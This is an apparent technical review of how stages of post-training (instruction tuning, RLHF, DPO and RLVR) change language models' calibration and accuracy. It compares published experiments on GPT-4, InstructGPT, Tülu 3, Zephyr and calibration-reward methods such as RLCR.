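OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-4*, states more bluntly that RLHF does not improve exam performance and that "without active effort, it actually degrades it". The 74.0% is therefore the score after OpenAI had worked to prevent a loss, though the company doesn't describe that work.

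The exam scores and the calibration plot also come from different procedures. For the exams, OpenAI had the model write an explanation, sampled at a temperature of 0.3, and took the answer letter from that. For the plot, OpenAI read the probabilities of the answer letters directly. The plot uses MMLU questions instead of exam questions, and the report gives MMLU accuracy only for the base model (86.4%). Readers therefore can't tell whether accuracy rose or fell on the questions where calibration got worse.

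Sharpening makes sampled answers more accurate by favoring the top option, but the low temperature of 0.3 already provides most of that gain. In the earlier four-option example, it would raise the untuned model's accuracy from 42% to 59%, and always taking the top option would give 60%. Tuning that only sharpened could therefore add just one point on such a test while badly damaging calibration. The real numbers would differ because OpenAI applied the temperature to every token of an explanation. A flat exam average and a tenfold rise in ECE fit well with tuning that only sharpened, but they also fit with tuning that improved some skills and harmed others.

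### The alignment tax

OpenAI had already seen tuning lower test scores a year earlier, with InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF made GPT-3 worse on several public benchmarks, and they called the loss an "alignment tax", the price in ability of getting a model to behave as its developers want. They published separate scores for the versions they trained. These are for the largest size, 175 billion parameters, with a few solved examples in the prompt:

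| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Instruction tuning | RLHF | RLHF with original text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE (does a passage imply a statement?) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

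Higher scores are better in every row. DROP, which requires counting and comparing as well as reading, is one of the closest to a reasoning test. Plain RLHF lowered the DROP score by more than seven points, but it raised the score on RTE, which also requires inference, by almost ten.

The gap between the second and third columns only approximates the effect of reinforcement learning, because the RLHF model wasn't trained from the instruction-tuned model in the table. Ouyang and colleagues trained that instruction-tuned model for 16 passes over the example answers, but started RLHF from a different version, trained for two passes with some of GPT-3's original training text mixed in.

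To reduce these losses, they kept training the model to predict ordinary text during reinforcement learning. The resulting model, InstructGPT, is shown in the last column. It recovered most of the losses and beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model worked less well. On the smallest model, even 100 times the usual penalty failed to restore the DROP and SQuADv2 scores, and it sharply lowered the reward. In theory, a heavy enough penalty keeps the optimum close to the original model, so either the penalty was still too light or training stopped well short of the optimum. Mixing in ordinary text may be the sort of "active effort" behind GPT-4's flat exam scores, but that is a guess.

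Mixing ordinary text prediction into RLHF training might also protect calibration, because that prediction is trained with log loss, which rewards accurate probabilities. Ouyang and colleagues ran a related test on CrowS-Pairs, a set of paired sentences that differ in the social group they mention. They used entropy to measure how evenly each model divided its probability between the two sentences, with 1 bit for an even split and 0 for complete certainty. Average entropy was 0.41 for GPT-3, 0.24 for the instruction-tuned model, 0.33 for the RLHF model, and 0.41 for the RLHF model with ordinary text mixed in. When the prompt asked for a respectful completion, however, the average for that last model fell to 0.24, compared with 0.36 for GPT-3.

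Neither sentence in a pair is correct, so these figures can't show overconfidence. But the instruction-tuned model had the most lopsided probabilities of the four, which is hard to reconcile with any simple account in which instruction tuning leaves a model's probabilities alone and reinforcement learning then distorts them. Its long training may explain this. Ouyang and colleagues kept training after the first pass, when the loss on unseen examples had stopped improving, because people preferred the results. Nakkiran and colleagues expect calibration only when a model has no easy way left to lower its loss, so they wouldn't expect it in a model trained well past that point.

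### A large gain on common misconceptions

TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that have a popular wrong answer, is the exception to the pattern of little change in GPT-4's results. OpenAI found that the base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, while the RLHF model did much better. Asked whether you can teach an old dog new tricks, the tuned model correctly chose "yes" rather than the proverb. It still missed a question about the surname of a guitarist named Elvis who was the son of an actor, choosing Presley instead of Perkins.

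When the base model ranks a myth first, sharpening would only make the model more likely to repeat it, so tuning must have changed which answer ranked first. The error-removal account predicts this change when raters recognize the myth. One weakness is that OpenAI did not check whether TruthfulQA questions were in the RLHF training data.

The InstructGPT results suggest that such a gain comes mostly from training on preferences rather than from imitating good examples. Ouyang and colleagues used an automatic grader to count the answers that were both true and informative. The share was 25% for GPT-3, 27% after instruction tuning, which trains the model to imitate good examples, 75% after RLHF, and 69% for the RLHF version with ordinary text mixed into training. Instruction tuning also raised the share of true answers, informative or not, from 28% to 52%, but nearly all of that increase came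 from replies that told the user nothing. Human graders also found an improvement from RLHF, which the paper describes as small but significant.

Preference tuning could also make the model evasive. In one version of the test, the prompt told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain. With this prompt, 88% of the RLHF model's answers were true, but only 38% were both true and informative. Ouyang and colleagues had told their labelers to reward epistemic humility, and they suspect this is why InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions.

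A base model that often repeats a myth can still be well calibrated on it. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, the larger base models were well calibrated on TruthfulQA as long as the prompt listed the answer options. This is better than the theory guarantees for questions built around popular errors, although the theory concerns answers that a model writes itself. OpenAI's calibration plot covers only MMLU, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4's calibration on misconceptions improved along with its accuracy.

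### One temperature for three tests

As a side experiment in a study of base models, Anthropic tested the calibration of an RLHF model it had tuned to be helpful and harmless. The researchers largely corrected the model's calibration by setting its temperature to 2.5, and they used the same temperature on three different evaluations.

To apply a temperature $T$, one raises each option's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. On a question with two options, $T=2.5$ has this effect:

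| Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 94% |
| 99% | 86% |
| 90% | 71% |

The first two figures on the left are almost the same, but after the correction they are eight points apart. If the corrected figures match the model's accuracy, the tuned model's confidence was still higher for more reliable answers, but the differences all fell within the last percentage point below certainty. The correction adds no knowledge, since it leaves the order of the options unchanged.

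The result is stronger because the same temperature worked on all three evaluations. If tuning had inflated confidence much more on one kind of question than on another, no single temperature could have corrected both. The researchers point to a similar pattern in Anthropic's earlier tests of gender bias, where RLHF models scored much like a base model sampled at a lower temperature.

The experiment still doesn't rule out that tuning made the model's confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, because calibration curves can return to the diagonal even when this has happened. Testing for it would require AUROC figures for the same questions before and after tuning. The repair also doesn't change the model's stated confidence.

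Anthropic's researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not correct. The warning matters more now because developers train their newest reasoning models with far more reinforcement learning than Anthropic used in 2022. OpenAI attributed GPT-4's loss of calibration to its "current post-training process", which leaves open whether another process would also reduce calibration.

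Developers could settle this by publishing their figures, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine later releases and found no equivalent of the 2023 plot. Independent researchers have turned to open models, where they can test the base and each later version separately, as Nakkiran and colleagues did with three versions of Mistral 7B.

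## Experiments on open models, stage by stage

The research institute Ai2 publishes its Tülu 3 models after every stage of tuning, so anyone can test consecutive versions on the same questions. It does the same for its OLMo models and also publishes many checkpoints from their initial training. Zephyr, an assistant based on Mistral 7B, also comes in separate instruction-tuned and DPO versions. Comparing consecutive versions shows the effect of a stage, but not whether the training data or the training objective caused it, because each stage changes both.

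### Where the accuracy gains come from

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) gives the accuracy of Tülu 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, before and after preference tuning:

| Test | After instruction tuning | After DPO | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 65.9% | 82.2% | +16.3 |
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 30.6% | 45.1% | +14.5 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 60.4% | 63.8% | +3.4 |
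| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 33.8% | 39.7% | +5.9 |

Training on preferences helped the small model far more with mathematics than with exam knowledge. But Lambert and colleagues found that DPO barely changed the 405B model's GSM8K score and lowered its MATH score. The larger model may have had less room to improve on school arithmetic, but that can't explain the drop on MATH. Part of the small model's gain may come from writing out its steps more fully, or from giving its final answer in a form that the grader accepts. Either would help on GSM8K and do little for questions answered with a single letter. The scores alone can't separate these effects from better reasoning.

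It is harder to isolate what instruction tuning contributes, because a base model's score partly reflects how well it keeps to the answer format. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 275 checkpoints of three OLMo 2 models. Early checkpoints often produced no valid answer to multiple-choice questions, even with five examples in the prompt. On three general tests (school science, pronoun reference and predicting the last word of a passage), scores began to level off early in the initial training, long before instruction tuning.

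*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) measures a narrower skill, recalling information from earlier in the prompt. The OLMo 2 7B base model failed in 194 of 400 cases, the instruction-tuned model in 58, the DPO model in 49 and the final RLVR model in 48, so nearly all of the improvement came with instruction tuning. The researchers also trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the right item from the network's internal activity. It was 78.7% accurate on the base model, which recalled the item only 51.5% of the time. This suggests that the base model sometimes had the information internally but did not output it, as the elicitation theory would predict. Instruction tuning also raised the probe's accuracy to 95.3%, so it changed more than the format of the reply.

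RLVR raised the 405B model's MATH score by 7.4 points. A higher score of this kind doesn't have to mean that the model can solve more problems. Researchers check this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, this is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) tested Tülu 3.1 8B on problems from a 2023 American mathematics competition and found that the RLVR model did better than the DPO model with 16 attempts but worse with 256. Sharpening would have this effect, because it makes rare solutions rarer. Suppose a model solves one problem in 5% of attempts and another in 1%, and training raises the first rate to 50% and lowers the second to zero. Averaged over the two problems, single-attempt accuracy rises from 3% to 25% and pass@16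 rises from 35% to 50%, but pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%.

Reinforcement learning on one skill can also weaken another. *Olmo 3* (2025) includes a branch that applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* tracked a version from this branch trained on programming tasks. The model's accuracy on a recall test fell from 59% to 51% over 2,400 steps.

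### Two studies that blame different stages

In the best-known stage-by-stage experiment on calibration, Zhu and colleagues attributed the worsening mainly to instruction tuning. They trained LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, using two datasets. Alpaca has 52,000 instruction-response pairs that an OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written tasks. OpenAssistant is a collection of conversations written by volunteers, from which they took 11,000 single exchanges in English. They cut the datasets to the same size for the comparison and trained for three epochs, or passes over the data.

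The experiments measured the probability of a single token in three settings: the next token of ordinary text, the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and the answer letter on MMLU. Instruction tuning generally worsened calibration. Tuning on Alpaca did more harm than tuning on OpenAssistant, and in almost every run the harm grew with more training. On MMLU, one epoch of OpenAssistant left the model better calibrated than the original LLaMA, perhaps because it had learned to follow the instructions, but further epochs quickly reversed this. Accuracy stayed roughly level through all the tuning.

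Zhu and colleagues suspect that Alpaca did more harm because its examples are more alike. When they mapped the responses by meaning, Alpaca's formed tight clusters, while OpenAssistant's were spread more evenly. They call this explanation mostly intuition. The datasets also differ in who wrote them, and the experiment didn't vary diversity while keeping the writers the same.

They then applied PPO to the model that had been trained on Alpaca for three epochs. Its ECE didn't get significantly worse, even after three epochs of PPO. This result doesn't fit the popular claim that RLHF worsens calibration.

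The Zephyr comparison by Nakkiran and colleagues suggests the opposite. They tested the base model Mistral 7B, an instruction-tuned version, and a version further trained with DPO. As in their other tests, they measured confidence by agreement among sampled replies, here 50 per question. When the models answered in complete sentences, the DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, while the base and instruction-tuned versions were better calibrated.

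The same paper also reports a much wider survey, with more than 650 tests of models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The tuned models were typically overconfident, but when they reasoned step by step, they were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on harder mathematics. Whether tuning makes models overconfident at reasoning therefore depends on how hard the problems are.

The disagreement over instruction tuning is smaller than it looks. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory does not guarantee calibration after several passes over a small dataset, when the model begins to fit the particular examples. This is consistent with both the worsening with each epoch in LLaMA-7B and the milder result for Zephyr, which was instruction-tuned on 200,000 dialogues. ChatGPT wrote those dialogues, so synthetic data alone is not enough to ruin calibration.

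### Why PPO looked harmless and DPO did not

The disagreement over preference tuning is harder to resolve because the two experiments differ in so many ways.

| | Zhu and colleagues | Nakkiran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | LLaMA-7B | Mistral 7B |
| Preference method | PPO with a reward model | DPO |
| Weights trained at that stage | Low-rank adapters | All |
| Source of the preference labels | GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
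| Confidence measure | Probability of the next token | Agreement among 50 answers |

GPT-4 supplied the labels in both cases, so the labels can't explain the difference. Neither experiment used human feedback. The experiments test the training methods that RLHF uses, but they can't show what human raters would have taught the model.

Low-rank adapters (LoRA) are a plausible reason for PPO's mild effect. LoRA freezes the original weights and learns a small correction, so a weight matrix $W$ becomes $W+BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. One of LLaMA-7B's 4,096 by 4,096 matrices holds about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 16, the size used for PPO, holds about 131,000. When Zhu and colleagues tested adapters in instruction tuning, the models with adapters were better calibrated than the fully tuned ones in all three settings, and extra epochs often changed their ECE by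 only about 0.001. But the researchers never ran PPO on all the weights, and they don't report how far it raised the reward. We therefore can't tell whether PPO is harmless to calibration or changed these models too little to do much harm.

Could the confidence measure be responsible instead? Probably not for the damage from DPO. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, used the probability of the answer letter, as Zhu and colleagues had on MMLU, and still found a large effect. They tested Ai2's tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, whose stages match those of Tülu 3, on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions:

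| Training so far | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 0.149 | 0.237 |
| Instruction tuning and DPO | 0.251 | 0.282 |
| Instruction tuning, DPO and RLVR | 0.252 | 0.282 |

DPO added ten points of calibration error, and RLVR added almost none. The table doesn't include the base model, but Luo and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.095 for its close predecessor, Llama 3 8B. If the two base models are similarly calibrated, instruction tuning also raised calibration error, by about half as much as DPO.

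Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on MMLU with four wordings of the instruction to reply with a letter, and ECE ranged from 0.102 to 0.133. A gap of 0.03 between training stages could therefore easily come from the prompt, but a gap of 0.10 would be much harder to explain that way.

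Tülu 3.1 changed only the final reinforcement learning stage, so these medical results cover the same step from instruction tuning to DPO that raised GSM8K accuracy by 16 points and MMLU accuracy by more than three points in the Tülu 3.1 comparison. In this family of models, preference tuning coincided with better scores on reasoning tests and worse calibration on a medical exam. This is only one family, though, and no single test in the comparison has both measurements.

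*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) comes closest to isolating the effect of the training objective. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B in different ways on the same data. In instruction tuning, the model learned to produce the correct label. In DPO, it learned to prefer the correct label to a randomly chosen wrong one, or to an empty reply on arithmetic and trivia questions. Instruction tuning gave well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. Since the data were the same, the objective must account for the difference. However, the model had already been tuned before the experiment, and the DPO pairs contrasted right answers with wrong ones rather than recording human preferences.

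The form of the DPO loss helps explain such a result. For one pair of answers it is

$$-\log\sigma(\beta m),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $m$ is how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one. Suppose there are many yes-or-no questions that the model can't tell apart, and "yes" is right for 60% of them. With log loss, the model settles at 60%. With DPO, the average loss is lowest when $\sigma(\beta m)=0.6$, or $\beta m=\ln(0.6/0.4)\approx 0.405$. *Know When You're Wrong* used $\beta=0.05$, which gives $m\approx 8.1$ and multiplies the odds of "yes" by about 3,300. A model that started at 50% would end up at 99.97%. Real training usually stops well before this point, but the pull toward certainty is strong.

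With $\beta=1$, the same model would end at exactly 60%. The strength of the penalty could therefore determine whether preference tuning damages calibration, and it could fully explain why the PPO and DPO results differ. None of these experiments varied it, and Zhu and colleagues don't list the value they used.

The order of training may also matter, though this is another untested possibility. PPO started from a model that three epochs of training on Alpaca had already made badly overconfident, so its calibration had less room to get worse. DPO started from a better-calibrated Zephyr model. Running PPO on a well-calibrated instruction-tuned model, with all its weights trainable, would test both this explanation and the effect of adapters.

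### Sharpening at every stage

ECE may not show where the excess confidence comes from. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted near-certain answers. They asked each version of Tülu 3 8B and its base model 22,267 short factual questions, many about obscure people and places. An answer counted as near-certain if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 95%. The fourth column below is calculated from the two before it.

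| Stage | Near-certain and right | Near-certain and wrong | Wrong, as a share of near-certain answers | First-token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% | 3.63 |
| Instruction tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% | 2.82 |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% | 2.15 |
| RLVR | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% | 1.94 |

Huang and colleagues stress that near-certain errors grew more than thirteenfold, from 63 to 852. Near-certain right answers also nearly quadrupled, so part of the growth in errors comes from the model giving near-certain answers more often. The share of near-certain answers that were wrong is more informative, and it tripled to 13%. Even that share does not by itself prove overconfidence, because a three-token answer with an average token probability of 95% has a total probability of only about 86%.

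Entropy, in the last column, fell at every stage, meaning the model spread its probability less evenly over possible first tokens. Instruction tuning accounts for about half of the total fall, DPO for most of the rest and RLVR for about an eighth. In the Zephyr family, entropy fell from 3.15 to 1.98 with instruction tuning and to 0.70 with DPO, again a roughly even split. By this measure, instruction tuning and DPO both do much of the damage.

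However, entropy at the first token is an imperfect measure of confidence in an answer. Zephyr's instruction-tuned version tends to reply in sentences, so its first token may be "The", and lower entropy may only mean that its replies begin more predictably. Sentences also distort the count of near-certain answers, because ordinary words with several good alternatives lower a sentence's average probability. That is why the instruction-tuned version had only 13 near-certain errors, against 186 for its base model. With the threshold at 80% instead of 95%, it had 1,473 errors above the threshold, against 1,341 for the base model.

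The prompt also affects confidence. Huang and colleagues tested three other tuned models with both their usual chat formatting and the bare prompts given to the base models. For Llama 3 8B, near-certain errors rose from 18 in the base model to 637 with chat formatting, but only to 108 without it, so formatting accounts for about 85% of the increase. The figure is about 66% for Qwen3-8B and 49% for Mistral 7B. These counts don't support their conclusion that changes to the weights account for most of the added confidence. In a stage-by-stage comparison, switching to a chat prompt could likewise account for some of the apparent effect of instruction tuning, but it would not affect later comparisons between chat models.

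The paper also has inconsistencies that make its exact ratios unsafe to quote. It gives 63, 38 and 23 near-certain errors for the Llama 3.1 8B base model in different tables covering the same question sets. For Mistral 7B, accuracy falls after tuning in one table and rises in another. The direction of the stage-by-stage trend is more credible because it matches the medical results on instruction tuning and DPO. The results differ for RLVR, which left ECE unchanged on medical questions but added 231 near-certain errors in this paper.

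Two further findings suggest that much of the added confidence is sharpening rather than a loss of knowledge. Luo and colleagues (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with its released assistant version, layer by layer, on MMLU. On questions where both models chose the same answer, their internal predictions stayed close through the layers but the assistant's final confidence was higher, so tuning seems mostly to have raised confidence there. On questions where they chose different answers, the predictions split sharply at some intermediate layer, so tuning seems to have changed how the model worked on those questions.

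The other finding comes from the medical test, for which the 2025 paper by Luo and colleagues also reports Brier scores after correcting each version with a single temperature. These were 0.213 after instruction tuning, 0.212 after DPO and 0.212 after RLVR. Before the correction, the DPO model looked much worse than the instruction-tuned one. One temperature could not have closed that gap if DPO had seriously weakened the link between confidence and correctness without raising accuracy to compensate.

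## Experiments that change the reward or correct the probabilities

Researchers can test why tuning changes a model's calibration by changing a suspected cause and keeping the rest of the training the same. If reward models make language models overconfident by favoring confident replies, correcting that bias in the reward model should lower stated confidence. If human raters are the only cause, the overconfidence should disappear when the reward depends only on whether the answer is right.

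### Reward models that mark down doubt

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* tested how reward models score identical answers with different stated confidence. The researchers took replies from RewardBench, a collection of better and worse replies to the same prompts, and added a line giving a confidence from 0 to 10. One copy of each reply got a random number from 7 to 10 and the other a number from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, whether the reply was good or bad. When the better reply had low confidence and the worse reply had high confidence, the models scored the worse reply higher far more often than they had without the numbers.

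Raters probably didn't teach the reward models this directly, because preference data rarely include confidence scores. The reward models may have generalized from the way raters judged ordinary wording.

The researchers then ran PPO on an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B with several versions of the reward. In one version, they first retrained the reward model to prefer high confidence on replies that raters had chosen and low confidence on replies that raters had rejected. In another, they left the reward model alone and adjusted its score:

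$$r=\hat r+2(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the score of the reply without its confidence line, $\bar r$ is a running average of recent scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. A reply that scores one point above average gains 0.8 if the model states 90% confidence and loses 0.8 if it states 10%. For a reply below average, the signs are reversed. Neither scheme needs the right answer, because both use the reward model's assessment of quality in place of correctness.

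These are the results on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, when the model answered without writing out its reasoning:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Average stated confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 71.8% | 0.208 | 93% | 0.59 |
| Ordinary PPO | 76.4% | 0.173 | 94% | 0.58 |
| PPO with prompts that ask for confidence | 77.5% | 0.222 | 99.7% | 0.51 |
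| Same prompts, retrained reward model | 77.1% | 0.121 | 89% | 0.56 |
| Same prompts, adjusted score | 77.0% | 0.046 | 82% | 0.58 |

The average confidence is at most the sum of accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE), and it equals that sum if the model is overconfident at every level of confidence.

When the ordinary reward model scored replies that included a confidence level, stated confidence rose to almost 100%. Changing only the reward model brought it down to 89% and barely affected accuracy. This is good evidence that a reward model's preference for confidence can make a language model overconfident. However, the corrections mainly lowered confidence across all answers. With the adjusted score, ECE fell to 0.046, but AUROC was no higher than after instruction tuning.

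The paper states that ordinary PPO worsens calibration, but its results are mixed. Across six tests, each with and without written reasoning, PPO lowered Llama 3 8B's ECE in nine of twelve cases. On GSM8K with written reasoning, the model's accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and its ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26. The model's stated confidence was already about 98% and could rise little further, so the higher accuracy narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy. Without written reasoning, Mistral 7B's ECE rose on five of the six tests, by less than 0.02 each time.

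A DPO version of the correction also improved discrimination. On GSM8K with written reasoning, it cut the ECE of a DPO-tuned Mistral 7B from 0.42 to 0.19 and raised AUROC from 0.53 to 0.72, and accuracy rose from 57% to 62%. Some of this improvement came from the extra training data, since ordinary DPO on the same data reached an ECE of 0.35 and an AUROC of 0.60.

The RewardBench test compared only high and low confidence, so it can't show whether reward models reward certainty or penalize doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) separated the two by including plain replies when it used an open reward model to score answers to questions about capital cities. Plain replies such as "It's..." averaged 4.03, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's..." averaged 0.82, and hedged ones such as "I think it's..." averaged −1.86. This reward model penalized hedging heavily,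 but it didn't reward emphasis over a plain statement.

They also examined four preference datasets used to train that reward model, which provide some of the missing evidence on raters' own choices. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones, but they also favored plain texts over emphatic ones by 9%. The reward model scored plain replies 5.89 points above hedged ones, which means odds of about 360 to 1 under the Bradley–Terry assumption. It seems to have greatly amplified a slight tendency in its data.

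Even the slight tendency to reject hedged answers may not be a bias against doubt. When Zhou and colleagues prompted nine released models to express their certainty, hedged answers were right 32% of the time and emphatic ones 53%. Raters who simply preferred correct answers would therefore have rejected hedged answers more often. The comparison of chosen and rejected texts doesn't control for correctness.

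Plain wording can mislead people as much as emphatic wording. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people hard questions about capital cities and only the opening words of an AI's reply, then asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on emphatic and plain replies nearly 90% of the time, and on hedged replies about 10%. A reward that removes hedges can therefore make users overconfident in a model even if its replies contain no emphatic wording.

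In a longer version, other groups played 50 rounds with feedback. One group saw five confidently worded wrong answers in the first 20 rounds, then made the right decision in 86% of the remaining rounds, even though the wording was by then reliable. A group that had instead seen five hedged right answers recovered to 98%.

### Overconfidence without raters

In RLVR, no person or reward model judges the wording. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* describes training Qwen3-8B, an already post-trained model, this way on mathematics problems. Average accuracy on five sets of competition problems rose from 49.0% to 60.4%. On one of those sets, the 2024 AIME, an American high school contest, confidence based on token probabilities rose from about 88% to more than 98%.

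The average ECE nevertheless fell from 0.311 to 0.248. The paper bases its claim of growing overconfidence on positive calibration error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy and rose from 0.312 to 0.362. By the printed formula, this error is part of ECE and can't exceed it, so the reported values make sense only if the researchers averaged over just the answers in the overconfident bins. On that reading, the overconfident answers became more overconfident while total calibration error shrank. For stated confidence, both measures fell, but AUROC dropped from 0.61 to 0.53, so the stated numbers became almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

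*Beyond Binary Rewards* has a cleaner starting point because it applied RLVR directly to a base model, Qwen2.5-7B. The training data came from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. The researchers removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so many questions had incomplete evidence. After training, the model was wrong on 37% of similar questions. Its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37, and its AUROC was 0.50. A model with the same error rate would get these scores if it gave every answer 100% confidence.

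A model that always reports full confidence has an ECE equal to its error rate, so any gain in accuracy looks like better calibration. This behavior produced opposite results in different tests. On HotpotQA, accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0% and ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37. On six other question sets, accuracy barely changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

Accuracy and calibration error can also rise together when training involves no raters. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) applied RLVR to two models that had already had some post-training, using mathematics problems with numerical answers, and tested both on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The larger model, with 30 billion parameters, improved from 54.0% to 59.9%, while the ECE of its stated confidence rose from 0.25 to 0.40. This is the pattern described in the popular claim about RLHF, but the training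 here rewarded only correctness.

Overconfidence can therefore grow without human preferences, though the PPO experiment with the ordinary reward model suggests that they can add to it. Both kinds of training lack a penalty for confident errors.

These experiments also show that not all models start out calibrated. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* reports an ECE above 0.3 on competition problems for every model before RLVR. The paper calls these models "base", but they include Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already tuned as an assistant, so the result doesn't contradict the good calibration of base models' answer probabilities. Qwen2.5-7B is a true base model, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.53 on HotpotQA and 0.39 on mathematics. Base models can therefore have well-calibrated answer probabilities and still be badly overconfident when they state their confidence as a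 number.

### Rewarding calibration directly

If the missing penalty is the problem, adding one should help. *Beyond Binary Rewards* introduced a method called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model writes an answer and a confidence $q$, and its reward is

$$R=z-(q-z)^2,$$

where $z$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

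$$p-\big[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\big]=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, the probability that the answer is right. That reward is $p^2$, which increases with $p$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.36 when the model states 60% confidence and 0.20 when it states 100%.

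Not every proper scoring rule would work here. If log loss replaced the Brier score, an answer given with an honest 50% confidence would earn $0.5-0.69=-0.19$ on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0. The model would earn more by deliberately answering wrong whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. The Brier score avoids this because its penalty never exceeds 1.

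On HotpotQA, RLCR reached 62.1% accuracy with an ECE of 0.03, compared with 63.0% and 0.37 for RLVR. RLCR's confidences were lower and also better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.69 compared with 0.50 for RLVR. In a separate run on mathematics, RLCR reached 72.7% accuracy with an ECE of 0.10, compared with 72.9% and 0.26 for RLVR.

RLCR models also write an analysis of their uncertainty before they state a confidence, which could have explained the improvement. To test this, the researchers prompted the RLVR model to write the same kind of analysis, but its ECE fell only to 0.34. The RLCR model without the analysis had an ECE of 0.09, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

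The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. On the six other question sets, ECE was 0.21, less than half RLVR's but still large. The model sometimes gave high confidence to several incompatible answers to the same question, so its confidences summed to more than 100%.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* argues that RLCR lowers accuracy because training for accuracy and training for calibration push the network in opposite directions. Training for accuracy makes right answers more probable, which also raises average confidence if the model tends to be more confident in right answers. But an overconfident model needs to become less confident. The proof of this conflict holds accuracy fixed when calculating how to reduce the calibration error. Higher accuracy also narrows the gap between an overconfident model's confidence and its accuracy, and the two goals need not conflict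 once the calculation includes this effect.

In some experiments, accuracy was lower after RLCR than after RLVR. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, accuracy on MATH was 36.3% after RLVR and 28.8% after RLCR. With Qwen3-8B, average accuracy over the five benchmarks was 57.4% after RLVR, when the model was also prompted to state its confidence, and 56.5% after RLCR.

The paper's own method rewards the reasoning and the confidence separately, so that each reward affects only its own part of the reply. With the Llama model, it reached 36.5% accuracy on MATH and an ECE of 0.20, compared with an ECE of 0.35 for RLVR. On the Qwen benchmarks, it averaged 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.128. Separating the rewards removed the loss of accuracy in these experiments, even if the general proof fails.

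Finlay and colleagues compared several calibration rewards under the same training procedure. Their own method, also named CALIBER, has the model state one confidence before it starts reasoning and another after it answers. The first should match the share of the model's attempts at the question that succeed, and the second should match whether this particular answer is right. These are the results for the 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics:

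| Reward | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.162 | 0.53 | 83.3% |
| RLCR | 0.029 | 0.81 | 82.6% |
| Confidence stated only before reasoning | 0.023 | 0.51 | 82.8% |
| Confidence stated before and after (CALIBER) | 0.022 | 0.80 | 81.7% |

The three calibration rewards produce almost the same ECE. However, the model that stated its confidence only before reasoning gave nearly the same number every time, close to its average accuracy, so a user couldn't tell which answers to trust. The ECE figures are probably somewhat too low, because Finlay and colleagues used the same mathematics questions to choose which version of each model to report.

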